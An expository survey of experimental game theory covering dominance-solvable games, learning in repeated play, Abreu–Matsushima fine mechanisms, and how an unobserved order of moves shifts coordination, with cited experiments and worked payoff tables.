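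The behaviour of subjects who had a dominant strategy helps to explain why half of the decisions still missed the equilibrium. Subjects whose own ranking made one strategy strictly dominated chose that strategy about a quarter of the time, and a third of subjects did so at least once. If Row players whose ranking made U dominant chose it only 74 per cent of the time in the game above, Column would earn 3.74 from L and 4.04 from R, so R would be the better choice even if Column knew Row's ranking.

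The payment rule may have caused some of these errors. Each game had only a 1 in 32 chance of determining a subject's earnings, because the experimenters paid for the rankings seven times out of eight to discourage subjects from misstating them. A mistake that cost €1 in the game therefore cost about 3 cents in expectation. The rate of dominated choices was almost the same whether or not opponents would see the rankings (26 and 24 per cent), which is some evidence that subjects did not misreport their preferences to mislead opponents.

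Subjects in both treatments also tended to choose strategies that could not lead to their lowest-ranked outcome, and strategies that could lead to their highest-ranked one. In every version of the L/R game described above, R contains Row's lowest payoff. A Row player who wants to avoid that payoff will choose L without forming any opinion of Column, and an experimenter can easily mistake this choice for doubt that Column will avoid a dominated strategy.

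### Asking subjects to think through each part

If subjects choose badly because they overlook part of the problem, leading them through it should help. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) tried this at the University of Nottingham in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, using eight three-by-three games that they did not select for dominance-solvability. For each game, 100 subjects ranked all the payoff pairs, estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each strategy, and then chose their own strategy with the rankings and estimates still on the screen. Another 94 subjects chose a strategy without the first two tasks.

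The extra steps had no significant effect on choices. Subjects who went through them chose the equilibrium strategy 27 per cent of the time in games with a single equilibrium, against 31 per cent for those who did not. The shares of choices that fitted level 1 and level 2 were also about the same in both groups.

The stated beliefs let us look for mistakes directly, because a choice that is not a best reply to the subject's own beliefs can't be due to doubt about the opponent. Only 54 per cent of choices were best replies, counting only the subject's own money. A random choice among three strategies would be a best reply about a third of the time.

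Concern for the other player explained little of the rest. When the researchers used each subject's ranking of the payoff pairs instead of the money, the rate rose from 54 to 57 per cent. Almost all of the rise came from the 44 subjects whose rankings showed a dislike of unequal payoffs. Their rate rose from 54 to 61 per cent. The rate stayed at 55 per cent for the 55 subjects who ranked by their own payoff.

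Subjects were more likely to miss the best reply when doing so reduced their expected payoff only slightly. They were also more likely to miss the best reply when it could lead to the lowest payoff in the game, even if their own beliefs made that payoff unlikely. These results limit what an experimenter can learn by asking Row how likely Column is to choose r. If Row says 90 per cent when the threshold is 57 per cent and still chooses L, doubt about Column does not explain the choice. But because subjects often fail to act on their stated beliefs, a choice that agrees with a stated belief is weaker evidence that the belief caused it.

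### Which treatment isolates which cause

The first step, which needs no new data, is to compare Row's payoff from L with the average payoff from R, weighted by the shares of Column players who chose r and l. If L gives more, as it did in the first and third Paris tables, choosing it was not a failure. If R gives more, the following treatments help to find the cause.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it | What else could produce the result |
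|---|---|---|---|
| Row's own mistake | Replace Column with a program that always chooses r, and tell Row so | Row still chooses L | Row does not believe the announcement, or gains too little from R to care |
| Doubt that Column will avoid l | Lower only Column's payoff at (R, l) | Fewer Row players choose L | Chance, in small samples; a generous Row would have less reason to choose R, so generosity would hide the effect |
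| Doubt about what Column wants | Show Row how Column ranks the outcomes | More Row players choose R | The ranking draws Row's attention to Column's side of the game |
| Concern for Column's earnings | Change only what L gives Column | Row's choices change | Row expects Column to reward or punish the choice |
| The display | Show the same payoffs as a table and as a tree, with simultaneous choices in both | More Row players choose R from the tree | Different instructions, or the same subjects playing both versions |

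Row's choices may not vary with Column's payoffs, either because Row trusts Column whatever the payoffs are or because Row never looks at them. The program treatment helps to tell these apart. If Row often plays L against people, regardless of Column's payoffs, but rarely plays it against the program, Row probably doubts people in general without working out what they stand to lose.

The number of subjects it takes to detect an effect depends heavily on the cause being tested. The share of L choices fell from 66 per cent in Beard and Beil's first version to 47 per cent in their fourth. Detecting a fall of that size with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level takes about 100 pairs in each version. They had 35 and 32 pairs. Detecting a display effect as large as the one Schotter and colleagues found takes only about 16 pairs in each version.

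## When repeated play reaches the equilibrium and when it does not

Most of the choices described so far were people's first, and practice corrects such choices in some experiments but not in others. In the Traveler's Dilemma, students were close to the equilibrium after ten rounds when the penalty was high and far from it when the penalty was low. Repeating a game with the same partner creates a new game with its own equilibria, so an experimenter has to check that the prediction still applies before asking what subjects learned.

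### Partners and strangers

Under fixed matching a subject meets the same partner in every round, and under random matching the experimenter draws a new partner each time. This can make a large difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the game pays each player 2 if both choose C and 1 if both choose D, and pays 3 to a player who chooses D against C. Suppose also that the same pair plays again with probability δ after every round, and that each player chooses C until the other chooses D, then always chooses D from then on. A player who follows this plan expects 2/(1 − δ) in total, while one who chooses D from the start expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). A player therefore earns at least as much by following the plan if δ is one-half or more.

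Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, although D strictly dominates C in any single round. An experimenter who counts every C as a mistake may be misclassifying best replies.

Always choosing D is also an equilibrium, so each player has to guess which equilibrium the other will play. If the other follows the cooperative plan with probability p and otherwise always chooses D, cooperating earns more when p is above (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 1 when δ = 0.5, 1/3 when δ = 0.75, and 1/9 when δ = 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that subjects cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but at high rates only when cooperating earned more even for players with considerable doubts about their partners.

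Van Huyck, Wildenthal and Battalio (2002), in *Tacit cooperation, strategic uncertainty, and coordination failure*, studied this problem in repeated dominance-solvable games. Tacit cooperation is cooperation without a spoken agreement, and strategic uncertainty is doubt about what the other player will do when everyone knows the payoffs. Wildenthal (2001), in *Learning from repeated games*, had earlier introduced a matching rule called T-Death and applied it to two dominance-solvable games.

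If both partners know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that subjects cooperate in early rounds and defect later, and that they switch sooner as they gain experience.

Fixed partners can do better than the equilibrium even in the four-round game, where no single cell is better for both. If Row always plays B, while Column plays R three times in ten and L otherwise, Row averages 2.2 and Column 3.1, compared with 2 and 3 at (M, C). Few pairs are likely to find that arrangement. Column has a more tempting way to beat the equilibrium in the game where L gives both players 4 and (R, r) gives Row 6 and Column 3. By playing l against R, Column loses 2 points once but earns 1 point more in every later round in which Row plays L for fear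 of being punished again. Column comes out ahead if that fear lasts more than two rounds. Against a stranger, Column only loses the 2 points, since the next Row player has not seen the punishment.

Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, divided 30 subjects into two halves and rotated the pairings over 15 rounds, so that nobody met the same opponent twice or met one whom their own earlier play could have influenced through other people. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, had 18 subjects play 17 rounds, so that each met every other subject once. Both schemes limit the length of an experiment, because n people allow only n − 1 rounds with new partners, or n/2 rounds if influence through third parties must also be ruled out. Long experiments have to reuse partners, since 160 rounds of the stricter scheme would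 need 320 people.

Changing partners also slows learning, as Sefton and Yavaş point out, because one opponent's past choices are a poor guide to the next opponent's. One subject's choice in round 2 can affect everyone in the session by round 10, so the choices in a session are not independent. Katok and colleagues therefore treated each session as a single observation in their main tests, which gave them five observations per treatment from about 90 subjects.

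Feedback matters as much as how players are matched. When Row moves first and Column responds, a Row player who chooses L never finds out whether Column would have chosen r, and so can go on wrongly fearing l for any number of rounds. When both choose from a table, the experimenter can announce Column's choice after every round, even when Row played L.

### How a tie can stop the learning

Learning theory gives strong results about strict dominance when players meet strangers and get good feedback. Milgrom and Roberts (1991) showed that players who eventually drop any strategy that does badly against the others' recent play end up using only strategies that survive repeated strict elimination. Samuelson and Zhang (1992) proved similar results for evolutionary processes, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population. These results do not extend to weakly dominated strategies,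 and the game where L gives both players 4 shows why.

Let x be the share of Row players who choose R and y the share of Column players who choose r, in two large populations that meet at random. On average R earns Row 6y and L earns 4, while r earns Column 2x more than l. In the replicator dynamics, a standard evolutionary model, each strategy spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage:

x′ = x(1 − x)(6y − 4)

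y′ = 2x·y(1 − y)

The share of R grows only while y is above two-thirds. The share of r never falls, but its growth is proportional to x, so it fades if Row players give up R first. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that y²(1 − y)/(1 − x) stays constant along any path, which determines whether y passes two-thirds before R dies out.

If play starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, the quantity is 0.139. Since y is below two-thirds, R becomes less common. As R disappears, 1 − x approaches 1, so y²(1 − y) must approach 0.139, which happens when y is near 0.57. Play settles there, with every Row player choosing L and 43 per cent of Column players still choosing the weakly dominated l because doing so does not lower their payoff.

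If x starts at 0.3 and y is the same as before, the quantity is 0.179. Since y²(1 − y) cannot exceed 4/27, or about 0.148, R cannot disappear. Column players learn fast enough for y to pass two-thirds, R starts to spread, and play reaches (R, r). If half of the Column players start with r, the threshold for reaching (R, r) is a starting share of R just under 16 per cent. The first choices of Schotter's subjects, 43 per cent R and 80 per cent r, are well within the range that leads to (R, r).

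How much Column loses by choosing l affects which starting shares lead to (R, r). In the Goeree and Holt B game where l cost Column only 2 cents, 48 per cent of Row players first chose R and 75 per cent of Column players first chose r. From those shares, the same dynamics drive out R and leave about 79 per cent of Column players on r, below the 86 per cent needed to make R worthwhile for Row. If l had cost Column 60 cents, the same starting shares would have led to (R, r).

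Real subjects also make random errors, which might make the prediction hold by keeping a few Row players on R. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied this in a simplified ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can refuse it at a cost to both. They found that the threat to refuse can persist if responders make more errors than proposers.

The same happens in the L/R game. Suppose newcomers who pick at random constantly replace a small fraction of each population. Near L, the newcomers on Row's side sometimes choose R, so Column players learn to choose r, while the newcomers on Column's side move y back towards one-half. For very small fractions, play can stay near L only if Column's fraction is more than about 5.8 times Row's. This difference is large but not absurd, because when nearly every Row player chooses L, Column players lose almost nothing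 by choosing l, while a Row player who tries R loses noticeably.

Experience has not helped subjects much in experiments on weak dominance. According to Wang, the subjects in Brandts and Holt (1995) did not learn to use forward induction over eight periods. Forward induction means inferring what a player plans to do next from their refusal of a safe payoff. However, eight periods is too short to distinguish slow learning from no learning.

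Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) studied a game in which a firm tries to keep a rival out of its market. Repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies predicts that the established firm has no advantage, but in the experiment it tended to keep the market. The subjects seem to have believed that whoever moves first has an advantage, and in an earlier version of the study they concluded that learning did not remove this belief (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness 2003).

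### How long strict dominance takes

If r paid Column 0.1 more than l even when Row played L, the dominance would be strict. After R had almost vanished, y would keep rising slowly until it passed two-thirds, and R would then become more common again. With a margin of 0.01, the rise would take about ten times as long. In theory play would still reach the equilibrium, but an experiment might end first.

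Each further round of dominance makes play take longer to reach the equilibrium, because a player has no reason to take the next step until the other player's newer choices outweigh the old ones. In the four-round game, suppose that Row starts with B and Column carelessly plays R for ten rounds of play. After that, each chooses the best reply to the other's past choices, weighting every past round equally.

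| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | B | R |
| 11–27 | B | L |
| 28–82 | T | L |
| 83–155 | T | C |
| 156 onwards | M | C |

It takes 155 rounds to undo the effect of ten careless choices. Most stages are longer than the one before because new choices must outweigh a longer history. If both players remember only the last ten rounds, they reach (M, C) by round 31.

Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, proved a general result of this kind for computer programs that learn only from their own noisy payoffs. They describe a game by the number of rounds of elimination it needs and the smallest payoff gap between a strategy and the one that dominates it. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee that a player does about as well, on average, as the best single strategy would have done. In some games that strict dominance solves,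 these algorithms need exponentially many rounds of play to drop all the strategies that elimination removes, because their accumulated history slows them down. Wu and colleagues designed an algorithm that gradually forgets old payoffs and needs only polynomially many rounds.

When payoffs are noisy, the number of trials any learner needs to tell that one strategy is better grows with the inverse square of the payoff gap, so halving the gap quadruples the trials. People do not learn exactly as these algorithms do, but Wu and colleagues cite evidence that people give extra weight to recent experience, which should help them here.

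The patent race of Rapoport and Amaldoss is the usual example of repeated play reaching the equilibrium. Two firms invest in research, the one that invests more wins a prize, and neither gets its investment back. In the best-known version, the strong firm has 5 units to invest, the weak firm has 4, the prize is 10, and nobody wins a tie. Investing 5 always brings the strong firm 10, while investing nothing leaves it with 5, so it should never invest nothing. The weak firm then cannot win by investing 1 and should drop that option. In the same way, the strong firm drops 2, the weak firm drops 3, and the strong firm drops 4.

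Each deleted investment is strictly dominated, by 5 units in the first step and by 1 unit in each later step. The strong firm is left with investments of 1, 3 and 5 and the weak firm with 0, 2 and 4, and in equilibrium both randomise. Because elimination does not solve the whole game, success here means that subjects eventually stop choosing the deleted investments. Wang reports that subjects achieved three steps of iteration, which took 160 periods.

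Subjects do not always learn to avoid a dominated strategy in 50 rounds. In *Persistence or decay of strategic asymmetric dominance in repeated dyadic games?* (Colman, Pulford and Crombie, 2025), 30 pairs of students played three three-by-three games 50 times each, with the same partner throughout. In each game, one strategy strictly dominated one of the other two. Each game has two pure-strategy equilibria, so dominance eliminates one strategy but does not solve the game. Subjects chose the dominated strategy 15, 30 and 23 per cent of the time in the three games. When other students had played a set of 18 games, including these three, only once each, between 0.7 and 2.5 per cent of choices were dominated.

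Colman and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that repeated games have more equilibria, so a dominated choice can be rational. The other is that the earlier subjects were mostly students of economics, mathematics and computer science. The first explanation does not fit the first of the three games. Both equilibria in that game gave each player £80, the highest payoff in the table, so partners could not gain by agreeing to use the dominated strategy.

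Weak incentives are a more likely cause. The experimenters paid five of the 120 subjects for their average over the 50 rounds of one of the three games, so even an £80 mistake in a single round cost a subject about 2 pence in expectation. The pairs also made 150 decisions in about half an hour. Subjects who thought aloud while playing were often guessing at a pattern in their partner's choices, or hoping for one.

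### Fines for the first to stray

The hardest test of repeated strict dominance comes from a device that the economists Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed in 1992. It is meant to steer players to an outcome that an organiser has chosen, using a fine too small to deter anyone in the original game. The standard example starts from a game in which two people each choose red or blue. If both choose red, each gets 480 points. If both choose blue, each gets 240, and otherwise neither gets anything. When Sefton and Yavaş tried this game with 12 pairs, 22 of the 24 choices were red.

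Suppose the organiser wants both players to choose blue. The device divides the game into T equal pieces. Each player writes down a sequence of T colours, and the organiser compares the two sequences place by place. A red match earns 480/T and a blue match 240/T. Whoever has the earliest red pays a fine F, and both pay if their first reds come at the same place.

With eight pieces and a fine of 90, a red match earns 60 and a blue match 30. If both players start with red, a player who changes the first choice to blue gives up 60 but avoids the fine. If the opponent starts with blue, the change earns 30 and may also avoid the fine. Starting with blue therefore strictly dominates starting with red. Once both players know that nobody will start with red, the same argument applies to the second choice, and so on to the eighth. Only the all-blue sequence survives, and nobody pays the fine. With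 T pieces, the argument holds whenever the fine F is above 480/T, so even a tiny fine works if there are enough pieces.

Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal doubted that people would follow such a long chain, and Abreu and Matsushima replied that their instinct was that the device would do reasonably well. Sefton and Yavaş tested this with 90 students at Pennsylvania State University. They kept the fine at 90 and used 4, 8 or 12 pieces, with 30 students in each version. Each student played 14 paid rounds against changing opponents. The table shows how many points a player gains or loses by placing the first red one position later or earlier than the opponent, instead of at the same position.

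| Pieces | Points for a red match | First red one place later | First red one place earlier | Does theory predict all blue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | −30 | −60 | No, it allows many equilibria |
| 8 | 60 | +30 | −30 | Yes |
| 12 | 40 | +50 | −20 | Yes |

The results were the opposite of the prediction. With 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 students submitted an all-blue sequence in the last round. In the last seven rounds with 8 and 12 pieces, only about one sequence in thirty was all blue. Almost everyone began with blue and switched to red once, after about three or four blues, however many pieces there were. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people apply dominance about four times and then stop, which leaves more red pieces in a longer sequence.

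Subjects may also stop at four for a reason that does not depend on how far they can reason. Suppose that in the eight-piece game opponents switch after 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 blues, each equally often. A player who switches after four blues then earns 252 points on average, against 240 for three, 246 for five and 120 for all blue. Switching in the middle is the best reply, so learning would not lead subjects to switch later. The middle is also the best reply in the twelve-piece game if opponents' switch points are spread evenly from one blue to seven. Switching one step later than opponents is clearly better only when most of them switch at about the same place.

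This reasoning also helps explain the four-piece game. Two players who both choose all blue pay no fine, so if some opponents already choose all blue, a player choosing three blues has a strong incentive to add the fourth. If all opponents choose either three or four blues, adding the fourth is justified when one in six of them chooses four. In the longer games, most students stopped before they had enough blues to get that reward.

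In a second experiment, Sefton and Yavaş used a game in which both players earn most if both choose blue, the outcome the organiser wants, but red is the safer choice, as in the stag hunt. With 12 pieces, 38 per cent of sequences were all blue, and with four pieces 43 per cent. With eight pieces, 11 of 30 students began with all blue, but by the final round nobody chose it. The share of all-blue sequences was higher with 12 pieces than with eight, as the theory predicts, but it was highest with four, where the theory does not single out all blue.

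Katok and colleagues later compared the device with a version by Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry in which the players take turns. In the original game, each player earned 200 points if both chose red and 100 if both chose blue. The game was divided into ten pieces, and the fine was 50. In the simultaneous version, players submitted complete sequences as before. In the sequential version, they added one colour at a time, each seeing everything chosen so far, and whoever chose red last paid the fine. By choosing blue, the player who makes the final choice gives up at most a red match worth 20 and avoids the fine of 50. The other player foresees this and chooses blue too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move, back to the first.

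| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| All blue by both players, first paid round | 0 of 43 pairs | 3 of 44 pairs |
| All blue by both players, last round | 30% | 18% |
| All blue by both players, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Players who avoided dominated strategies | 95% | 98% (second movers) |

Subjects hardly ever failed the first step of dominance, and they started with an average of three or four blues, as in the earlier experiments. Unlike the earlier subjects, they kept learning, and by the last round most choices were blue. One likely reason is that more money was at stake. Placing the first red one place later than an opponent earned 30 cents more than matching, compared with 7.5 cents more with eight pieces and 12.5 cents more with twelve in the 1996 experiment. But these subjects also passed a quiz before playing and chose on computers that worked out their earnings,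 so the larger gain may not be the whole explanation.

Playing in turn did not help, although it spares players from working out the order in which to compare strategies. Drawing the tree had doubled the share of Row players who relied on Column in Schotter's two-by-two game, but ten pieces give a chain of 20 moves, and a player at the first move has to foresee all of them. Katok and colleagues found that results were better on average in the simultaneous version, but only one of the four differences they tested came close to significance (p = 0.08).

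Results also differed widely among the five sessions of each version. In the last seven rounds, the share of pairs reaching the predicted outcome ranged from zero to 59 per cent in the simultaneous sessions and from zero to 33 per cent in the sequential ones. In two of the simultaneous sessions, no pair reached it during those rounds. An experimenter who ran only one session could have reported either a fair success or a complete failure.

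Sefton and Yavaş suggested that fixed partners might do better, because each player could respond to what the same opponent had just done and move one step later each time. According to Katok and colleagues, Clark and Sefton found the device more successful with repeated partners when its target was the outcome best for both players. Dominance alone cannot explain this success because, as Katok and colleagues note, when the same two people play repeatedly, starting with red is a dominated choice only in the final round.

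## Changing who moves first without changing what anyone knows

In the experiment by Katok and colleagues, players who took turns could also see every colour chosen so far, so the two versions differed in information as well as in order. An experimenter can change the order alone by having Row choose first and then telling Column that Row has chosen, but not which strategy. Both players know these rules from the start. This unobserved move order leaves the payoffs and the information unchanged, yet in some games people choose differently.

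### Running the treatment

In Li (2007), *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, students in Shanghai read short instructions saying that one member of each pair would choose first and that the second would not know that choice. The computer drew the first mover at random in every round. In one experiment in Rapoport (1997), *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, each player put a card into a blue or a red box. With opaque boxes, play was simultaneous if nobody had a place in line, and sequential but unobserved if the players knew their places. Transparent boxes let later players count the cards, which gave ordinary sequential play.

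In a two-by-two game, a Column player who sees Row's move has four strategies, because Column can reply differently to each of Row's moves. A Column player who knows only that Row has moved has two strategies, the same as in simultaneous play.

Time pressure is a different treatment because a deadline cuts the time players have to think. Having players move in sequence with the first move hidden need not cut that time, but Column may use the wait to think longer than Row did. A careful designer therefore gives both players the same amount of time to study the payoff table.

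### Why standard theory predicts no change

Nash equilibria and the rounds of iterated dominance depend only on the payoff table, which stays the same if one player moves first and the other doesn't see the move. If Column thinks Row plays a strategy with probability p, Column's expected payoffs are the same whether Row has already chosen or is choosing now.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built into the foundations of game theory the idea that the order of moves doesn't matter unless it changes what players know. As Camerer (1997) explains in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, they reasoned that players who know what their opponents did must be moving after them, while players who don't know have no reason to care whether their opponents have already moved. Hammond (2007), in *Beyond Normal Form Invariance*, finds this convincing if the players really do hand complete plans to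 an umpire, but doubts that it holds for all other games.

The order of moves can still affect play by changing p, the player's guess about the other player. In a game with several equilibria, theory does not determine which one each player should expect, so even an irrelevant detail may help them expect the same one.

### The battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Camerer reports the payoffs and results from *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993).

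| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0,0 | 2,6 |
| **B** | 6,2 | 0,0 |

Row prefers the equilibrium (B, A) and Column prefers (A, B). In a third equilibrium, each player chooses B three-quarters of the time and earns 1.5 on average. The last three columns below are products of the observed shares, calculated as if the choices within a pair were independent.

| | Row chose B | Column chose A | Pairs at (B, A) | Row's average | Column's average |
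|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 62% | 35% | 22% | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| Row first, unobserved | 88% | 70% | 62% | 3.77 | 1.45 |

Moving first doubled Row's earnings and cut Column's by about a quarter. Column players who chose A in the second version were still right to do so, because A pays Column more than B if Row chooses B more than 75 per cent of the time. Row chose B 88 per cent of the time in that version, compared with 62 per cent in the first.

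Cooper and colleagues were mainly studying whether Row could signal an intention by turning down a sure payoff before the game. *Selten's Horse* (Sadanand and Tsakas, 2023) reports that Cooper and colleagues were puzzled that Row's favourite equilibrium prevailed whether or not the sure payoff was good enough to make the signal credible, and even when Row had no such option.

### Three games with more than two players

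Rapoport ran three experiments to find out whether such effects extend beyond two players. In the first, 45 students in Haifa played in groups of five, and each requested an amount from a common pool. If the requests added up to no more than the pool, everyone got what they had asked for, and otherwise nobody got anything. The students knew their position in the order but not what the others had requested. On average the first player asked for 139 units and the fifth for 102. In an earlier experiment with students from the same population, who could see the previous requests, the averages were 172 and 102. The gap between the first and fifth players was about half as large when they could not see earlier requests.

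The results for different pools do not fit the idea that order selects among equilibria. When everyone knew that the pool held exactly 500 units, any five requests adding up to 500 were an equilibrium, but position had no significant effect. In another condition, every pool size from 0 to 1,000 units was equally likely. A player who asks for r when all requests add up to R then expects r(1 − R/1,000), which is largest when r = 1,000 − R. That number is the same for all five players, so in the only equilibrium with positive expected payoffs each asks for 167. The students' average requests nevertheless fell from 182 in first position to 121 in fifth, a highly significant trend.

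The second experiment used the boxes. Seven players each had 6 shekels to keep or contribute. If at least four contributed, everyone received 12 shekels. A player gains by contributing only if exactly three others do. If players could see earlier choices, the first three would keep their money and leave the last four to contribute. Rapoport's 70 students contributed 19 per cent of the time in the first three positions and 39 per cent in the last three.

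This gap was absent from the first game, in which 10 of 35 students contributed in early positions and 10 of 35 in late ones. It appeared in the second game (4 of 35 against 14 of 35), after each student had switched to the opposite end of the line. The switch may have drawn their attention to their position, so an experimenter interested in first play should give each subject only one position.

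The third experiment gave three players a choice among a, b and c. They earned money only if all three chose the same letter, in which case one player got $10, another $6 and the third $2. Each letter favoured a different player. The 36 students chose the first mover's favourite letter 63 per cent of the time. The rate would have been one-third if they had chosen at random or always picked their own favourite. Second and third movers chose it almost as often (63 and 59 per cent) as first movers (66 per cent). But only 14 of the 36 students followed the order consistently, choosing the first mover's favourite at least 17 times in 20.

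Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, tested a game in which one player can throw away money before a coordination game to signal confidence about the outcome. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, describe a control treatment in which the first player threw away no money and only picked which of two coordination games to play. Although the pick signalled nothing, players in both games were significantly more likely to coordinate on the first mover's favourite equilibrium.

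### The Virtual Observability Refinement

Camerer suggested that players who know only that someone has already moved think much as they would if they had seen the move, and called this virtual observability. Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, turned the idea into a refinement, which is a rule for choosing among Nash equilibria. Capra and colleagues set it out in five steps:

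1. Take a game in which later players do not see earlier moves.
2. Keep the order, but treat every earlier move as if later players saw it.
3. Solve that game backwards from the last move.
4. If the result is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, predict it.
5. Otherwise, predict that the order makes no difference.

In the battle of the sexes with Row first, Column would reply B if Column saw A, giving Row 2, and would reply A if Column saw B, giving Row 6. Row therefore chooses B. Since (B, A) is a Nash equilibrium of the table, the refinement selects it, which is consistent with the results of Cooper and colleagues.

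The four-round game is solvable by strict dominance, and its only equilibrium is (M, C). If Row moved first and Column saw the move, Column would respond to T or M with C and to B with L. Row would get 1 from T, 2 from M and 1 from B, so Row would choose M and the outcome would still be (M, C). The outcome is the same if Column moves first.

A strictly solvable game can also fail the fourth step, as in this example.

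| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3,3 | 0,0 |
| **D** | 4,0 | 1,1 |

D strictly dominates U, and Column's best reply to D is r, so (D, r) is the only equilibrium. If Column saw Row's move, Row would do better to choose U, because Column would reply with l and Row would earn 3. But (U, l) is not an equilibrium of the table, because Row could switch to D and earn 4. The refinement therefore predicts that the order of moves has no effect. General Virtual Observability, a version by Capra and colleagues that omits the fourth step, predicts (U, l).

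Hammond finds the same conflict when two firms choose how much to produce. A firm would produce more than the equilibrium amount if its rival could see its output, but that larger output is not a best reply when the rival cannot see it. For any table with a single equilibrium, the refinement can only select that equilibrium or predict no change.

The L/R game, in which L gives both players 4, is different because both (L, l) and (R, r) are equilibria. The refinement selects the one the first mover prefers.

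| Game | First mover | Result if moves were seen | Equilibrium of the table? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Row | (B, A) | Yes | More (B, A) |
| Battle of the sexes | Column | (A, B) | Yes | More (A, B) |
| Four-round game | Either | (M, C) | Yes, the only one | No change |
| U/D game | Row | (U, l) | No | No change |
| L/R game | Row | (R, r) | Yes | More (R, r) |
| L/R game | Column | (L, l) | Yes | More (L, l) |

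In the last row of the table, Row would reply L after seeing l, giving Column 4, and R after seeing r, giving Column 3. Column therefore does best with l, and the refinement selects the equilibrium that weak elimination deletes. Column earns 4 from either strategy if Row plays L, so the prediction depends mainly on a change in what Row expects Column to play. An experimenter testing it should first check whether Row plays L more often when Column moves first.

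Muller and Sadanand (2003), in *Order of Play, Forward Induction, and Presentation Effects in Two-Person Games*, included a three-strategy game in which virtual observability and repeated dominance select different outcomes, and the battle of the sexes with and without a sure payoff for one player. Their 120 subjects played 1,800 one-shot games in all, in which moves were simultaneous, sequential but unobserved, or sequential and observed. Knowing the order of unobserved moves shifted choices from those in simultaneous play towards those in observed play, especially in the simpler games shown as tables. The effect weakened as the games became more complicated.

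Showing a tree seemed to make subjects think in sequence even when they chose simultaneously. This may also partly explain why Schotter's subjects chose R so much more often from a tree than from a table. A designer who wants to measure the effect of order should use a table in both versions, since a tree already suggests who goes first.

### Ultimatum and weak-link games

In the battle of the sexes, order might matter only because it tells players whose favourite equilibrium to choose. Weber and colleagues therefore also used a game in which everyone has the same favourite. In the weak-link game, each of three players chooses a number from 1 to 7, and a player's payoff in the version Li used is

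0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.1 × (own number)

If all three choose 7, each gets 1.3, and if all choose 1, each gets 0.7. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets 0.1. All seven outcomes in which the players choose the same number are equilibria. If later players saw a first choice of 7, their best reply would be 7, so the refinement selects the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7.

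Weber and colleagues also varied the order of moves in the ultimatum game. The responder must choose the smallest share to accept without seeing the offer. If the proposer moves first, the refinement predicts that the proposer keeps almost everything, because a responder who saw any positive offer would accept it. If the responder moves first, it predicts that the responder gets almost everything, because a proposer who saw the demand would meet it. They found that order affected behaviour in both games, "but not substantially".

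Li argued that the weak-link effect comes from playing repeatedly with the same people. In the original experiment, groups stayed together, the same person always moved first, and everyone learned the results after each round. A first mover who chose 7 and lost money had still shown the others what to expect in the next round. Li first repeated the experiment with fixed groups and, like Weber and colleagues, found that choices were about one level higher when players moved in order.

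Li then ran the unobserved order with nine students who changed groups after every round. The average choice fell from 3.3 in the first round to about 1.2 in the last three. In 28 of the 30 group results, at least one player chose 1. Another treatment kept the groups fixed and called players first, second and last mover, but had them choose at the same time. The effect was as large as in the original, so in fixed groups, labeling the order affects choices as much as having players actually move at different times.

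These results support Li's explanation less firmly than the conclusion that the effects "completely vanish" suggests. Li reports no simultaneous weak-link treatment with changing groups. Strangers might have done even worse without an order of moves, in which case the order helped a little. Nine students in one session are also a very small sample.

Li's two-person stag hunt includes both comparisons. Each player chooses Q, which pays 0.9 if the other also chooses Q and nothing otherwise, or P, which pays 0.6 or 0.3 depending on the other's choice. With changing partners, subjects chose Q in 42 of 200 decisions (21 per cent) when one moved first and in 50 of 220 (23 per cent) when they chose together. But the two simultaneous sessions differed far more than the treatments did, with 41 and 8 per cent choosing Q. With only four sessions, the experiment could have detected only a very large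 effect.

Repeated contact cannot explain every effect of order. In Rapoport's coordination game, students chose the first mover's favourite nearly twice as often as would be expected by chance, even though the computer reshuffled the groups and roles every round.

### Why order might matter

One explanation is that people follow a convention that whoever goes first gets their way. Cooper and colleagues conclude that giving one player something the other lacks creates a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for both to expect it. Rapoport suggests that subjects bring this expectation from games in which moving first is an advantage. The subjects in Brandts and colleagues' market-entry game seemed to expect the first mover to have an advantage even where repeated weak dominance gives no such advantage. Hammond derives a similar result from reasoning alone. If Row could speak after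 choosing, the only convincing message would be the one that leads to Row's best Nash equilibrium. Both players can work this out, so Row does not need to send the message.

Hammond's argument and virtual observability give different results in a version of Matching Pennies with a third strategy, Edge. Row wins a prize of 4 if the coins match, and Column wins it if they differ. Each player gets 1 if both choose Edge, and neither gets anything if only one does. If Column saw Row's move, Row would choose Edge, so virtual observability selects (Edge, Edge). Hammond's argument instead leads the players to choose randomly between heads and tails, which gives Row an average of 2.

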